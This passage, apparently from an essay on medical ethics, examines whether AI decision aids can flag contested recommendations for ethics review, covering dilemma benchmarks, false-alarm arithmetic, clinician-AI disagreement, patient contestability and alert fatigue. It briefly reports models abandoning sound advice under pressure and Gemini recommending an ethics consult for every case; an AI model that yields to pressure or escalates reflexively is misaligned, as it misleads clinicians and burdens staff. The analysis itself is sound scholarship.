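A proper test of detection would include cases with and without a moral conflict, and count both misses and false alarms. *MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with two sets of 100 medical dilemmas in Chinese. In the balanced set, neither side clearly outweighs the other. One example is whether a scarce kidney should go to a young patient whose habits may ruin it or an older one who follows medical advice. In the one-sided set, most people would see a clear priority, such as telling a patient who came for tests that he may have a rare disease, even though the news will distress him.

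Human annotators scored the answers, and experts reviewed the scores. The table totals these scores for four of the six models. A balanced dilemma counts as recognised if the model's answer acknowledged that both sides had weight. The third column counts one-sided dilemmas in which the answer took no clear side, a rough stand-in for false alarms.

| Model | Balanced dilemmas recognised (of 100) | One-sided dilemmas with no clear choice (of 100) | Balanced dilemmas with specific, reasoned guidance (of 100) |
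|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 | 44 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 78 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| LLaMa3-8B | 94 | 18 | 12 |

LLaMa3-8B was best at recognising balanced dilemmas, and it did not achieve this by labelling every dilemma balanced. GPT-4 was worst because it answered 70 of the balanced dilemmas in general terms without addressing the conflict.

Even software that matched the best of these results would raise many false alarms on a ward, where most recommendations are undisputed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are contested, and the software catches 94% of them while wrongly flagging 18% of the others. It would raise about 19 correct flags and 176 false ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The true false-alarm rate could be much lower, since an everyday prescription is easier to rule out than a one-sided dilemma. It could also be higher, because Jin and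 colleagues asked about each dilemma directly, whereas a real conflict may appear only in two lines of a nurse's note.

Other evidence also points to false alarms. The automated check that Chandak and colleagues used let through many drafts that physicians then rejected. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes an informal experiment in which Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, gave Google's Gemini several hypothetical cases, some simple and some complex. Gemini recommended an ethics consultation for every one. A recommendation that is the same for every case is useless as a trigger, though a model from 2024 may be a poor guide to current ones.

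Irrelevant detail is a further problem, because a patient's record contains far more of it than a test question does. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argued that ordinary test cases may inflate models' performance by highlighting the morally relevant features in advance. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues are more optimistic in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 invented situations, most of them outside medicine, then asked again after adding distractions such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history.

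The number of features on the lists often changed, but their content stayed much the same. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the lists for the plain and cluttered versions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for unrelated situations scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could pass by giving the same vague list every time, so stability does not prove that the lists were right. The instructions also told the models to look for moral features. Nearly every medical decision has some, so a trigger must also pick out the contested ones.

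### Reasons for and against machine advice

Much of the debate about ethics software concerns tools that give advice. Benzinger and colleagues gathered the arguments from 44 publications, 20 of them commentaries. Their search ended in September 2022. The papers discussed five tools, and only METHAD existed as a working prototype. Three of the others would predict what a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted.

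Supporters expect such predictions to be more accurate than relatives' guesses, so more patients would get the care they would have chosen and relatives would carry less of the burden. They also expect software to reach small hospitals and general practices that have no ethics service. Opponents fear that the software would reduce a person's wishes to statistics about similar people, and that it cannot show empathy or grasp context. It could repeat the biases in its training data, and a hospital could tune it to suit the budget. Some worry that staff would lose the moral sensitivity that comes from working through hard cases themselves.

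Not all of these reasons apply to software that only raises a flag. Empathy matters much less, because a person takes over once the flag appears. The software is also less likely to help small hospitals, since somebody has to receive the flag. Bias and the influence of money remain concerns, and they are harder to check. If an advisory tool favours the cheaper treatment, a doctor can read the advice and object, but nobody sees the flags that a badly tuned trigger fails to raise. Staff could also lose the habit of looking for conflicts if they expect the software to find them.

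Doctors in Germany gave similar reasons when Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists about a program that predicts patients' wishes. In their written answers, 122 named faster decisions as an advantage and 88 named objectivity. However, 146 feared that decisions would become less human, and 55 that doctors would rely on the program too much. The respondents were more positive about human ethics services. One wrote that a case review is valuable because it makes the team and the relatives pause and ask whether the treatment is good and whether the patient wants it. A flag could prompt that pause, but a ready answer might make it seem unnecessary.

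Two ethicists whom Kusterbeck interviewed suggested similar limits. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics centre at MedStar Washington Hospital Center, thinks AI tools can help clinicians identify ethical issues and decide what to ask, but that an ethicist should generally handle questions about a specific patient. Klugman fears that clinicians will use a chatbot to avoid an ethics consultation. He expects an algorithm to be easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the patient's chart.

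### If software can detect a conflict, why not let it decide?

Meier and colleagues thought that METHAD might give informal guidance in cases not important enough for an ethics committee, and that software might one day replace human ethical judgment in some settings. That prospect suggests an argument against any trigger that relies on software to find moral conflicts:

1. To recognise a moral conflict, software must understand the considerations on each side.
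2. Software that understands them can work out which side should prevail.
3. If it can work that out, ethics review adds nothing.

It would follow that a system good enough to flag a moral conflict is also good enough to resolve it. A hospital with a good detector would then not need ethics review, and a hospital with a poor one should not trust its flags.

Software can recognise some conflicts without much understanding. In the pancreatic cancer case, the record contains a wish for aggressive treatment and the software recommends palliative care. Comparing the two is enough to raise a flag, even if the software cannot judge which is right. This comparison would catch a case that most of the confidence and stakes rules miss. But it works only when someone has written the wish down, and few of the intensive care patients in the Taiwanese study had an advance directive. In the case of the girl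 with the broken elbow, nobody had objected and the problem was a missing consent. Finding that takes something closer to the understanding described in the argument.

LLaMa3-8B recognised 94 of the 100 balanced dilemmas but gave specific, reasoned guidance on only 12. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar gap inside the models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, on six kinds of moral concern, such as harm and fairness. The patterns for the concerns in a dilemma made up only part of the dilemma's own pattern, most of which was specific to the conflict. They conclude that the model represents the tension itself, not a judgment it has already reached. If so, software might detect a conflict without asking the model for a verdict. However, the study did not involve medical cases,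 and the method needs access to a model's internal workings, which hospitals rarely have.

Better models may close that gap, but a more basic one would remain. Software can work out that informed patients would disagree about the drug that may damage hearing, but it can't work out what the violinist would choose unless someone asks her. Krohmal says that talking to patients, relatives and staff often resolves disagreements that seemed entrenched, or brings out a fact that changes the question. Software may learn to hold some of those conversations, so this may be a limit only of today's systems.

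A program that flags cases for review can also be less accurate than one that settles them. Judging by its test results, a quarter of METHAD's recommendations would go against the ethicists if it advised on treatment. If it only raised flags, a mistaken flag would take a reader a few minutes to check, although a missed conflict would still go unreviewed.

Even if software one day gave better answers than any committee, review would still have a purpose, because knowing the best answer does not give anyone the right to impose it. Such software would be worth consulting, but it would have no standing to decide. When a competent patient refuses a transfusion, the refusal settles the matter because the decision is hers, whether or not she has weighed the risks better than her doctor. METHAD's early error came from weighing a refusal against years of life. For the newborn with bleeding in her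 brain, the parents and physicians have the standing to decide, and a court may have to if they cannot agree.

A defender of the argument can reply that an ethics consultant has no standing to decide either. The service only advises, so software that advised equally well could replace it. This is a good reply to the idea that standing alone justifies ethics review. But it is hard to determine whether software does advise equally well, because researchers still dispute how to measure the quality of ethics consultation, as Benzinger and colleagues point out. In the meantime, a human consultant can bring the son and daughter into one room, find out what neither has said, and answer to the hospital for the advice. A hospital should expect to re-examine these practical advantages as software improves.

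Another reason to separate detection from resolution, even when both work well, is that a model that gives too little weight to autonomy will tend to miss conflicts over autonomy and to resolve the ones it finds in the wrong direction. If the same model writes the recommendation, checks it and settles any dispute, nothing corrects the error. The ethical reasoning module that Bisson and colleagues propose would therefore be safer as separate software. Even then the protection is partial, because a second model may share the first one's error. In tests by Mitsuyama and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons.

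## Disagreement by clinicians or patients as a reason for review

Patients and the doctors who examine them have information that neither the software nor a second language model has. A hospital could therefore use their objections to trigger an ethics review, so nobody would have to predict which outputs will be contested. The drawback is that outputs nobody questions would not be flagged.

### The rule of disagreement

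The best-known version of this trigger applies to diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from the ways doctors already use second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a physician may consult a colleague, or an institution may require one, as Germany's breast screening programme does. Software could supply many of these opinions quickly and cheaply. Kempt and Nagel argue that it still cannot take the colleague's place:

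1. A physician who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague about the same evidence has to justify the final diagnosis. When the two agree, the physician has no reason to suspect a mistake.
2. Two physicians can resolve a disagreement by exchanging reasons.
3. Software cannot take part in that exchange, because it finds correlations and does not reason from causes. It also cannot bear responsibility for a mistake.
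4. A physician who disagrees with software therefore cannot responsibly settle the matter alone.

Kempt and Nagel's solution is the rule of disagreement. If the software confirms the physician's diagnosis, the physician may proceed. If it contradicts the diagnosis, another physician must give a second opinion, and the physician in charge then decides. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the risk of a misdiagnosis.

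They compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis and dies before explaining why. The doctor could not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since nobody could answer for it. They also consider tools such as LIME, which estimates which features of a case most influenced an output. They think these tools provide useful evidence that the physician still has to turn into reasons.

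The claim that software cannot exchange reasons looks weaker now that language models write out their reasoning and respond to objections. But Mishra and colleagues found that models often give up appropriate advice under pressure, so a doctor who wins an argument with one may learn little about whether the doctor's reasons are good. A human colleague who gives way after hearing those reasons provides better evidence.

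The rule also works only if the doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the software's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel expect that some doctors will look at the software's answer first and work backwards to match it. They suggest systems that respond only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics.

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same 10 patients. They will disagree on 180 patients, 90 that only the doctor got wrong and 90 that only the program got wrong. If a second physician reviews every disagreement, that physician sees 180 patients instead of 1,000 and has a chance to correct 90 of the doctor's 100 errors.

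### Whether agreement settles the matter

The other 10 errors go through with the software's apparent support. Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. Two physicians can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and can find this out only by comparing their reasons. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from the sound of the patient's lungs, while a program reaches the same answer from a marking on the X-ray that shows which ward took it. The doctor would be wrong to treat the program's answer as support for the diagnosis.

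Jongsma and Sand conclude that if the rule requires a second physician for disagreements, it must require one for agreements too. In the example, the second physician would then see all 1,000 patients and the software would save no time. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule and suggest more interpretable systems and better training for physicians.

Their symmetrical treatment of agreement and disagreement is too strict, at least when errors are unrelated. Half of the 180 disagreements in the example involve a mistake by the doctor, compared with 10 of the 820 agreements, so it makes sense to look harder at the disagreements. But this comparison depends on the errors being unrelated, which a doctor with one patient and one matching output cannot check.

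The rule has a different problem with contested outputs, where the second physician has no mistake to find. Suppose a dilemma splits a panel of 25 physicians 18 to 7. If the software recommends the majority's option and one of these physicians is on duty, there is a 28% chance that the physician disagrees. With a 22-to-3 split, the chance is 12%. Whether the hospital reviews the recommendation depends on who is working that day. Asking two of the physicians separately would raise the chance of at least one disagreement to about 49% in the 18-to-7 case. When a physician disagrees, the second physician will probably side with the software, but this shows only that more physicians hold that view.

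### A small clot and a high risk of bleeding

Jongsma and Sand later joined the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi in a broader criticism of rules for settling disagreements, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). The paper describes a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but it is small and in one of the smaller arteries.

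Doctors usually treat an embolism with anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but can cause severe bleeding. Some studies suggest that small clots do not always need treatment, particularly in patients who bleed easily, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An imaginary program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a patient with a small clot. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would withhold them and monitor the patient closely. Pozzi and colleagues test three ways to handle this disagreement.

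One response to a disagreement is to defer to the software. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that, as far as knowledge goes, a doctor should align her verdict with a superior system, though they worry about what this would do to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the software, PE-TER, and the doctor, Dr Parker, have different information. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that the patient fears anticoagulants because of earlier bad experiences. Good performance on past cases is not a reason to defer to the software about information it never received.

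The comparison group in the case also supports them. They describe PE-TER as comparing the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and who did best on the full dose. This patient has kidney disease and has bled before, so Dr Parker would have good reason to ask whether that was the right comparison.

The opposite approach is to overrule the software. The AMA, the World Health Organization and the European Union all call for clinicians to be able to override AI, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that such documents rarely give guidance on when a clinician should. Dr Parker might take PE-TER's recommendation as a reason to think again and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. Treating the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the output would hide that option. Pozzi and colleagues also cite a rollercoaster crash at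 the Alton Towers theme park in England, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They found little research on similar harm in medicine. Their criticism applies only to routinely overruling the software, since a doctor who is free to override an output can still learn from it.

The third approach is to consult a second physician, as Kempt and Nagel propose. Pozzi and colleagues object that treatment for an embolism must start promptly, so waiting could harm the patient. The second physician might also recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Delay matters less for other decisions. A patient with metastatic cancer can usually wait a day for another oncologist's view. Even Dr Parker could probably telephone a blood specialist while monitoring a stable patient.

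According to Pozzi and colleagues, all three approaches assume that every disagreement must be resolved and that the side with more authority on the facts should prevail. The approaches also assume that agreement is unproblematic and that disagreement makes the doctor and the software opponents. Pozzi and colleagues reject all four assumptions. A doctor can respond to a disagreement by repeating a test, changing a dose, postponing treatment or referring the patient to another specialist, without deciding which side is right.

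### Which disagreements need an ethicist

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to identify what a disagreement is about before choosing a response. They distinguish disagreements over which evidence to use, how much weight it deserves, and what is valuable. They do not assign each kind to a particular reviewer, but the distinction suggests a way to divide the work. The table applies it to the embolism case.

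| Source of disagreement | Example | Who can help first |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | PE-TER has the scan but no information about how the patient looks and feels | Dr Parker, by examining the patient and adding what is missing |
| Weight of the evidence | Both know about the earlier bleeding but differ on how much it raises the risk now | A specialist in blood disorders |
| Values | Both accept the same risks, but one gives priority to preventing a clot and the other to preventing a bleed | The patient, then an ethicist if the conversation cannot settle it |

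Values and evidence are hardest to separate in the second row. Suppose PE-TER and Dr Parker both estimate that, among 100 such patients, the full dose would prevent two further clots and cause five major bleeds. The full dose is then worthwhile only for a patient who considers a further clot more than two and a half times as bad as a major bleed. PE-TER and Dr Parker could share these estimates and still make different recommendations. As Pozzi and colleagues note, both recommendations would be cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeds.

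Suppose the specialist finds that the dose would cause only one bleed per 100 patients. Treatment becomes worthwhile for anyone who thinks a clot is more than half as bad as a bleed, which probably includes most people, and the dispute may end without anyone discussing values. In that case, an ethicist would have been the wrong person to consult about the original disagreement. If the estimate remains at five bleeds per 100, a second specialist can only repeat it, and the patient has to say which risk is worse. An ethicist becomes useful if the patient is too confused to answer, relatives disagree, or Dr Parker is unwilling to give the treatment the patient prefers.

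Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every disagreement would be unwise, but their argument is about rules that decide whose judgment prevails rather than rules that trigger review. A hospital could require the clinician to name the source of the disagreement. For example, Dr Parker could complete a short form when overriding PE-TER, recording whether the software lacked information, misestimated the risks or made a recommendation that conflicted with the patient's wishes. The hospital would consider ethics review only for a conflict with the patient's wishes, and only if the patient and the doctor had already talked.

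The form's usefulness would depend on the doctor's honesty and insight. A doctor who writes "The patient wouldn't want this" may be reporting a conversation or guessing, so the form should also ask who said it and when. Doctors may mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts, because they are used to defending their advice with evidence.

### Patients who object

Every rule so far requires the clinician to disagree, so a patient's objection alone would not trigger a review. In the pancreatic cancer case, the oncologist may well agree with the software, leaving the patient as the only person who objects.

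The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) lists four kinds of information on which this right depends: what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. Their chapter *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022) expands this into 14 requirements.

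The patient with cancer could use such information to ask whether the record contains an outdated assessment of their general condition, how the software performs for people their age, and whether the oncologist reached an independent view. The most important question for a contested output is how the software weighs a few more weeks of life against the side effects of treatment. That question does not fit neatly under any of the four headings, because accurate, unbiased software with good data can still reflect priorities that the patient rejects.

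Patients in the focus groups reported in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted similar powers to dispute a recommendation or correct it if they believed it was wrong. One wanted to know what the system was observing so that they could correct it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* goes further and argues that patients should help interpret the outputs, instead of merely stating their preferences and giving consent. The embolism patient's history with anticoagulants, for example, may reveal medically relevant facts about bleeding as well as a fear of it.

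*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* includes the right to question a recommendation, ask for clarification, and have a human review it or carry out a further assessment. It also warns that "consent is not contestability" and that refusing AI means little without a reasonable alternative. The right to a human reviewer also has limits. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* explains that European data protection law separates human intervention from the right to contest a decision. If a patient with cancer asks for a human review and the oncologist repeats the software's advice, the dispute remains unresolved.

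### Whether patients should be told

Patients cannot challenge AI's role in their care if they do not know it was used. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that hospitals rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a finding. It argues that patients who know are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice. In a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) listed the right to know that AI was involved, and how, as a minimum, alongside rights to contest, to a second opinion and to care without AI.

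Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no general duty to tell patients about decision aids. He answers four arguments for such a duty:

- **Risk.** Supporters say patients should know about errors and bias. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix or withdraw an unsafe tool, and that doctors do not have to warn patients about their own biases.
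- **Rights.** Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse AI based on patients' rational concerns about its effects on society. Hatherley thinks this proves too much, because patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system of controlling costs through insurers, and cannot simply refuse it.
- **Relevance to consent.** Some patients might refuse treatment if they knew. Hatherley answers that people also change their minds for bad reasons. In a homophobic society, many might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige the doctor to tell them.
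- **Autonomy.** Software can contain values that the patient does not share. Hatherley's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave a longer life priority over its quality. He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that the threat is negligible if the clinician knows the software's values and discusses the options properly.

Hatherley's last reply is the most important one for contested outputs, but it depends on clinicians knowing the reasons behind a recommendation, and often they cannot. A textbook usually gives its reasons, while software may show only the recommendation. If an oncologist does not know how the software weighs survival against toxicity, talking with the patient cannot correct for that weighting. Hatherley could say that the hospital should not use such a tool. Until hospitals meet that standard, telling patients about the software at least allows someone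 to ask about it.

Hatherley also fears that hospitals will use disclosure to avoid blame. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) share that concern in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* and argue that consent cannot excuse using a tool that lacks good evidence. For tools with that evidence, they distinguish uses that leave patients a real choice, such as talking to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy, from uses built into the hospital. For example, patients cannot practically opt out of a warning system that checks every record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

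Patients disagree about whether doctors should need their consent to use AI. In interviews about stroke care for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, one participant compared consent to AI with consent to organ donation, while another pointed out that nobody asks patients whether their doctor may use a computer. The law may not settle the question either. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients in the United Kingdom can refuse treatment for any reason, but it is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples.

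Patients need to know their alternatives to object to a contested output, and the disclosure debate can obscure this. The patient with cancer can reject palliative care without knowing that software recommended it. But if the oncologist reads the recommendation and never mentions third-line chemotherapy, the patient cannot object to losing an option they have not heard of. Doctors already have a duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and doing so is more urgent than telling them about the software.

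Information about the software matters more when the patient wants to know where the advice came from. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI is assisting and that a human remains responsible, then summarizes the tool's purpose and limitations in 30 seconds. Patients can read more and can choose a review by humans only. For a contested output, the clinician could usefully add one sentence on what the tool is designed to achieve, such as the longest possible survival.

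### A button that drew 74 requests

Even a well-informed patient needs a way to raise a concern. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York added a "Request Ethics Consultation" button to its patient portal. Kusterbeck reports that patients and caregivers made 74 requests, only one of which involved an ethics issue. Most of the others were about coordinating care, finding hospital resources, or frustration with the clinical team or the hospital. The hospital suspended the button after 19.5 months.

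Liz Blackler, who manages the ethics committee's programme, and her colleagues published the results in 2024 and concluded that hospitals must first teach patients what an ethics service does. She had earlier said, in Relias Media's *Patients Can Request Ethics Consults, But Almost None Do*, that many patients and families face ethical dilemmas but have no frame of reference for bioethics. Staff understand ethics services more easily. Relias Media's *Electronic Orders, Education Boost Requests for Ethics Consults* reports that an electronic order for clinicians at the same hospital did increase consultations.

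More than one of these patients may have had a moral disagreement with their doctors. Few patients would describe their objection as an ethics issue, and some complaints about a clinical team may have begun with a disagreement about treatment. The result does show that a button labelled "ethics" sorts requests badly. Patients could likewise use a button labelled "Contest this AI recommendation" for billing questions and missing appointments.

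Atlantic Health System, which has six hospitals, had better results with a brochure that explains what its ethics service does and which concerns it can help with. Jeanne Kerwin, a clinical ethics consultant there, told Kusterbeck that in years of use the brochure had never led to an inappropriate request from a patient or family. She did not say how many requests it had produced, so the lack of inappropriate ones may only mean that few people read it.

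Staff can sort complaints about care from disagreements about treatment. At Children's Minnesota, parents who contact the ethics service on their own usually have a complaint about their child's care, and the ethicists refer them to a social worker or family liaison. Most of the consultations that families request come through social workers, nurses or physicians who have told them about the service, and most of these concern treatment decisions. A nurse could ask every patient with a flagged or major recommendation whether they disagree with anything in the plan, and pass on the answer. The patient would not need to know the word "bioethics" or how the software works.

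But patients also need a way to request ethics review without going through their own team. Kerwin described a man with severe heart failure who wanted doctors to turn off the pump that was keeping him alive. His cardiac team refused because they thought he was asking for assisted suicide, so he called the ethics service himself. The ethicists took more than six months to bring him, his family and the team to a consensus, and the doctors then turned off the pump and kept him comfortable. No AI was involved, but if a decision aid had recommended keeping the pump on, the team would have agreed with it, and a trigger that relied on the team's objections would not have started a review.

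### When nobody objects

A bias shared by the doctor and the software will not produce a disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues discuss this as "false confirmation", Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for when a clinician and an AI are both wrong and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. Automation bias can also prevent disagreement, because a doctor may adopt the output before forming an independent view.

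In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, suppose the program learned from the decisions of similar doctors. The doctor and program are still wrong about 100 patients each, but 50 of the program's errors are now the same as the doctor's. They disagree about 100 patients instead of 180, and the second physician can correct at most 50 of the doctor's errors instead of 90. A hospital that counted disagreements would see them fall by almost half and might conclude that the software had improved.

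A hospital could detect this by having an independent physician review a random sample of the agreements. If the physician reviewed 200 and always found the right answer, the review would turn up about two errors if the mistakes were unrelated and about 11 if half of them were shared. This would require far fewer reviews than Jongsma and Sand's second opinion for every patient. It would not protect most patients, but it would show the AI oversight committee how much an agreement should reassure them. The reviewer would have to be free of the same bias, which is difficult if the whole profession has it. Doctors who accepted the race adjustment in kidney function results, for example, had no reason to disagree with the adjusted result.

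Value judgments shared by a doctor and a decision aid are harder to detect than shared errors, because no later test shows that the judgment was wrong. Suppose a man with advanced multiple sclerosis is unconscious with pneumonia and has no known relatives. A decision aid recommends comfort care because doctors usually chose it for similar patients. His doctor agrees, partly because she assumes that his quality of life was already poor. He might have disagreed strongly, but he cannot say so. If another doctor with the same assumption reviewed the case in a random check, they would find nothing to correct.

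The rule on unknown wishes, from the list of high-stakes decisions, would flag this recommendation because it applies whether or not anyone objects. An ethicist could then look for a friend, a care worker or a family doctor who knew how the man felt about his life. Objections are most useful when the people affected can speak and know their options. For patients who cannot speak, a hospital needs a trigger that does not depend on anyone objecting.

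## How many flags a hospital can handle

A trigger that works without an objection has to check every output, and nearly all of them are uncontested. Each wrong flag takes someone a few minutes to answer and makes the next flag easier to ignore. The fourth premise, that the benefit of ethics review outweighs its burden, therefore depends on how many flags a trigger raises and who has to answer them.

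### False alarms when conflicts are rare

Suppose a hospital's decision aids produce 2,000 outputs a day and 20 of them are contested. A trigger that catches 80% of the contested outputs flags 16. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,980, it adds 198 false alarms. Staff then receive 214 flags a day, of which 16, or 7.5%, are correct. Most flags are false because there are 99 times as many uncontested outputs as contested ones.

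In general, if a share p of all outputs is contested, and the trigger flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The table keeps s at 80% and p at 1% and changes only f.

| Uncontested outputs wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Share that are right | Flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 214 | 7.5% | about 78,000 |
| 1% | 36 | 45% | about 13,000 |
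| 0.1% | 18 | 89% | about 6,600 |

For half the flags to be right, the trigger could wrongly flag only 16 of the 1,980 uncontested outputs, or about 0.8%. Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged cases at about 20 times that rate in the test by Jin and colleagues, though those cases were harder.

Nobody has measured how many outputs are contested on an ordinary ward. If two a day were contested instead of 20, the trigger in the first row would still raise about 200 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct.

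Better software would solve only part of the problem, because even a trigger with no false alarms would raise 16 flags a day, or 5,840 a year. Some would be repeats, since a program that recalculates a patient's risk every morning can produce the same contested output for a week. If patients averaged five flags each, flagging each patient only once would cut 16 flags a day to about three.

### What ethics services handle now

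Fox and colleagues estimated that general hospitals in the United States performed a total of about 68,000 ethics case consultations a year. The least accurate trigger in the table would raise more than 68,000 flags in a single hospital.

The largest hospitals do far more consultations than the median of three a year, but still not many. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, hospitals with 500 or more beds averaged 74.5. Health Care Ethics USA's *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024) reports 9,759 consultations among 2.78 million admissions at 330 hospitals in 2021, or about one for every 285 admissions. Hospitals with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 a year. The trigger with no false alarms would multiply that by more than 36.

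The 330 hospitals had the equivalent of about 66 full-time ethics staff, or one for roughly every 150 consultations a year. At that ratio, 5,840 consultations would need about 40 full-time staff. The ratio is rough, because ethics staff also teach and write policy, and at many hospitals people do this work on top of another job.

These figures measure how many consultations people request from ethics services, not how many the services could handle, and some services have spare capacity. In Italy, 25 of the 48 ethics committees that offered consultation in the survey by De Panfilis and colleagues received no requests in 2016. But this spare capacity is probably not where it is needed. Fox and colleagues found that the number of consultations in US hospitals had almost doubled since 2000, with nearly all of the growth in hospitals with 400 or more beds, while the number of people doing the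 work had fallen slightly. Only 32% of respondents in hospitals with 500 or more beds thought their funding was sufficient, compared with 71% in those with fewer than 100. *Demand and Supply* (2023) found that protected time for ethics work in children's hospitals had also lagged behind the rise in consultations.

Most flags should not reach an ethicist, since a doctor can often settle a contested recommendation by asking the patient. If doctors and patients settled 90% of the correct flags, 584 a year would remain, almost four times the ethics caseload of an average large hospital. If they settled 97%, about 175 would remain, enough to double that caseload. Doctors or nurses would also have to dismiss the false alarms. At five minutes each, 214 false alarms a day would take almost 18 hours of staff time, and 36 would take three.

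The hospital could instead start from the number of cases its ethics service can take on. If that is two extra cases a week, the trigger can flag only two of the week's 14,000 outputs. Even if both flags were correct, the people at the bedside would have to handle the other 138 contested outputs. The trigger could still be worthwhile if it flagged the two gravest cases.

### Flags that staff dismiss

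Hospitals' long experience with electronic alerts has been mostly discouraging. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and note that clinicians' poor acceptance of such systems limits their benefit. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. If staff dismissed 90% of ethics flags regardless of whether they were right, fewer than two of the 16 correct flags a day would get any attention. Although the trigger would flag 80% of contested outputs, staff would attend to the flags on only 8% of them.

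Researchers call this alert fatigue. According to the same article, repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. Clinicians may be overloaded by their work and the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. An ethics trigger would need to raise fewer flags to address overload, and avoid repeating the same message to address desensitisation. Newton (2026) also found that hospitals need different remedies for different causes, including organisational changes as well as better software.

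Clinicians may override an alert for reasons other than fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may duplicate another, arrive at the wrong moment or fail to account for a known exception.

One genetic alert shows how much an alert's content affects whether doctors accept it. It warns doctors who prescribe ibuprofen or a similar painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% when the patient had no previous prescription for a drug of this kind and 40% when the patient had one. Some doctors may have renewed a familiar prescription out of habit, but many probably reasoned that the patient had already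 tolerated the drug.

The alert gave doctors information about this patient that they were unlikely to have. An ethics flag that reads "The patient asked on Monday to continue treatment" gives them a fact to act on or explain, but "This recommendation may raise ethical concerns" does not. The hospital should also record why staff dismiss a flag, because a dismissal with the reason "I have already discussed this with the patient" is a good outcome.

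### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

The best-tested graded flag for a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see most patients without a doctor, write their notes in an electronic record. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the notes each time the officer finishes a section, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines. It returns one of three colours with a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern, and the officer can open or ignore a yellow bell. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but can then keep the original decision.

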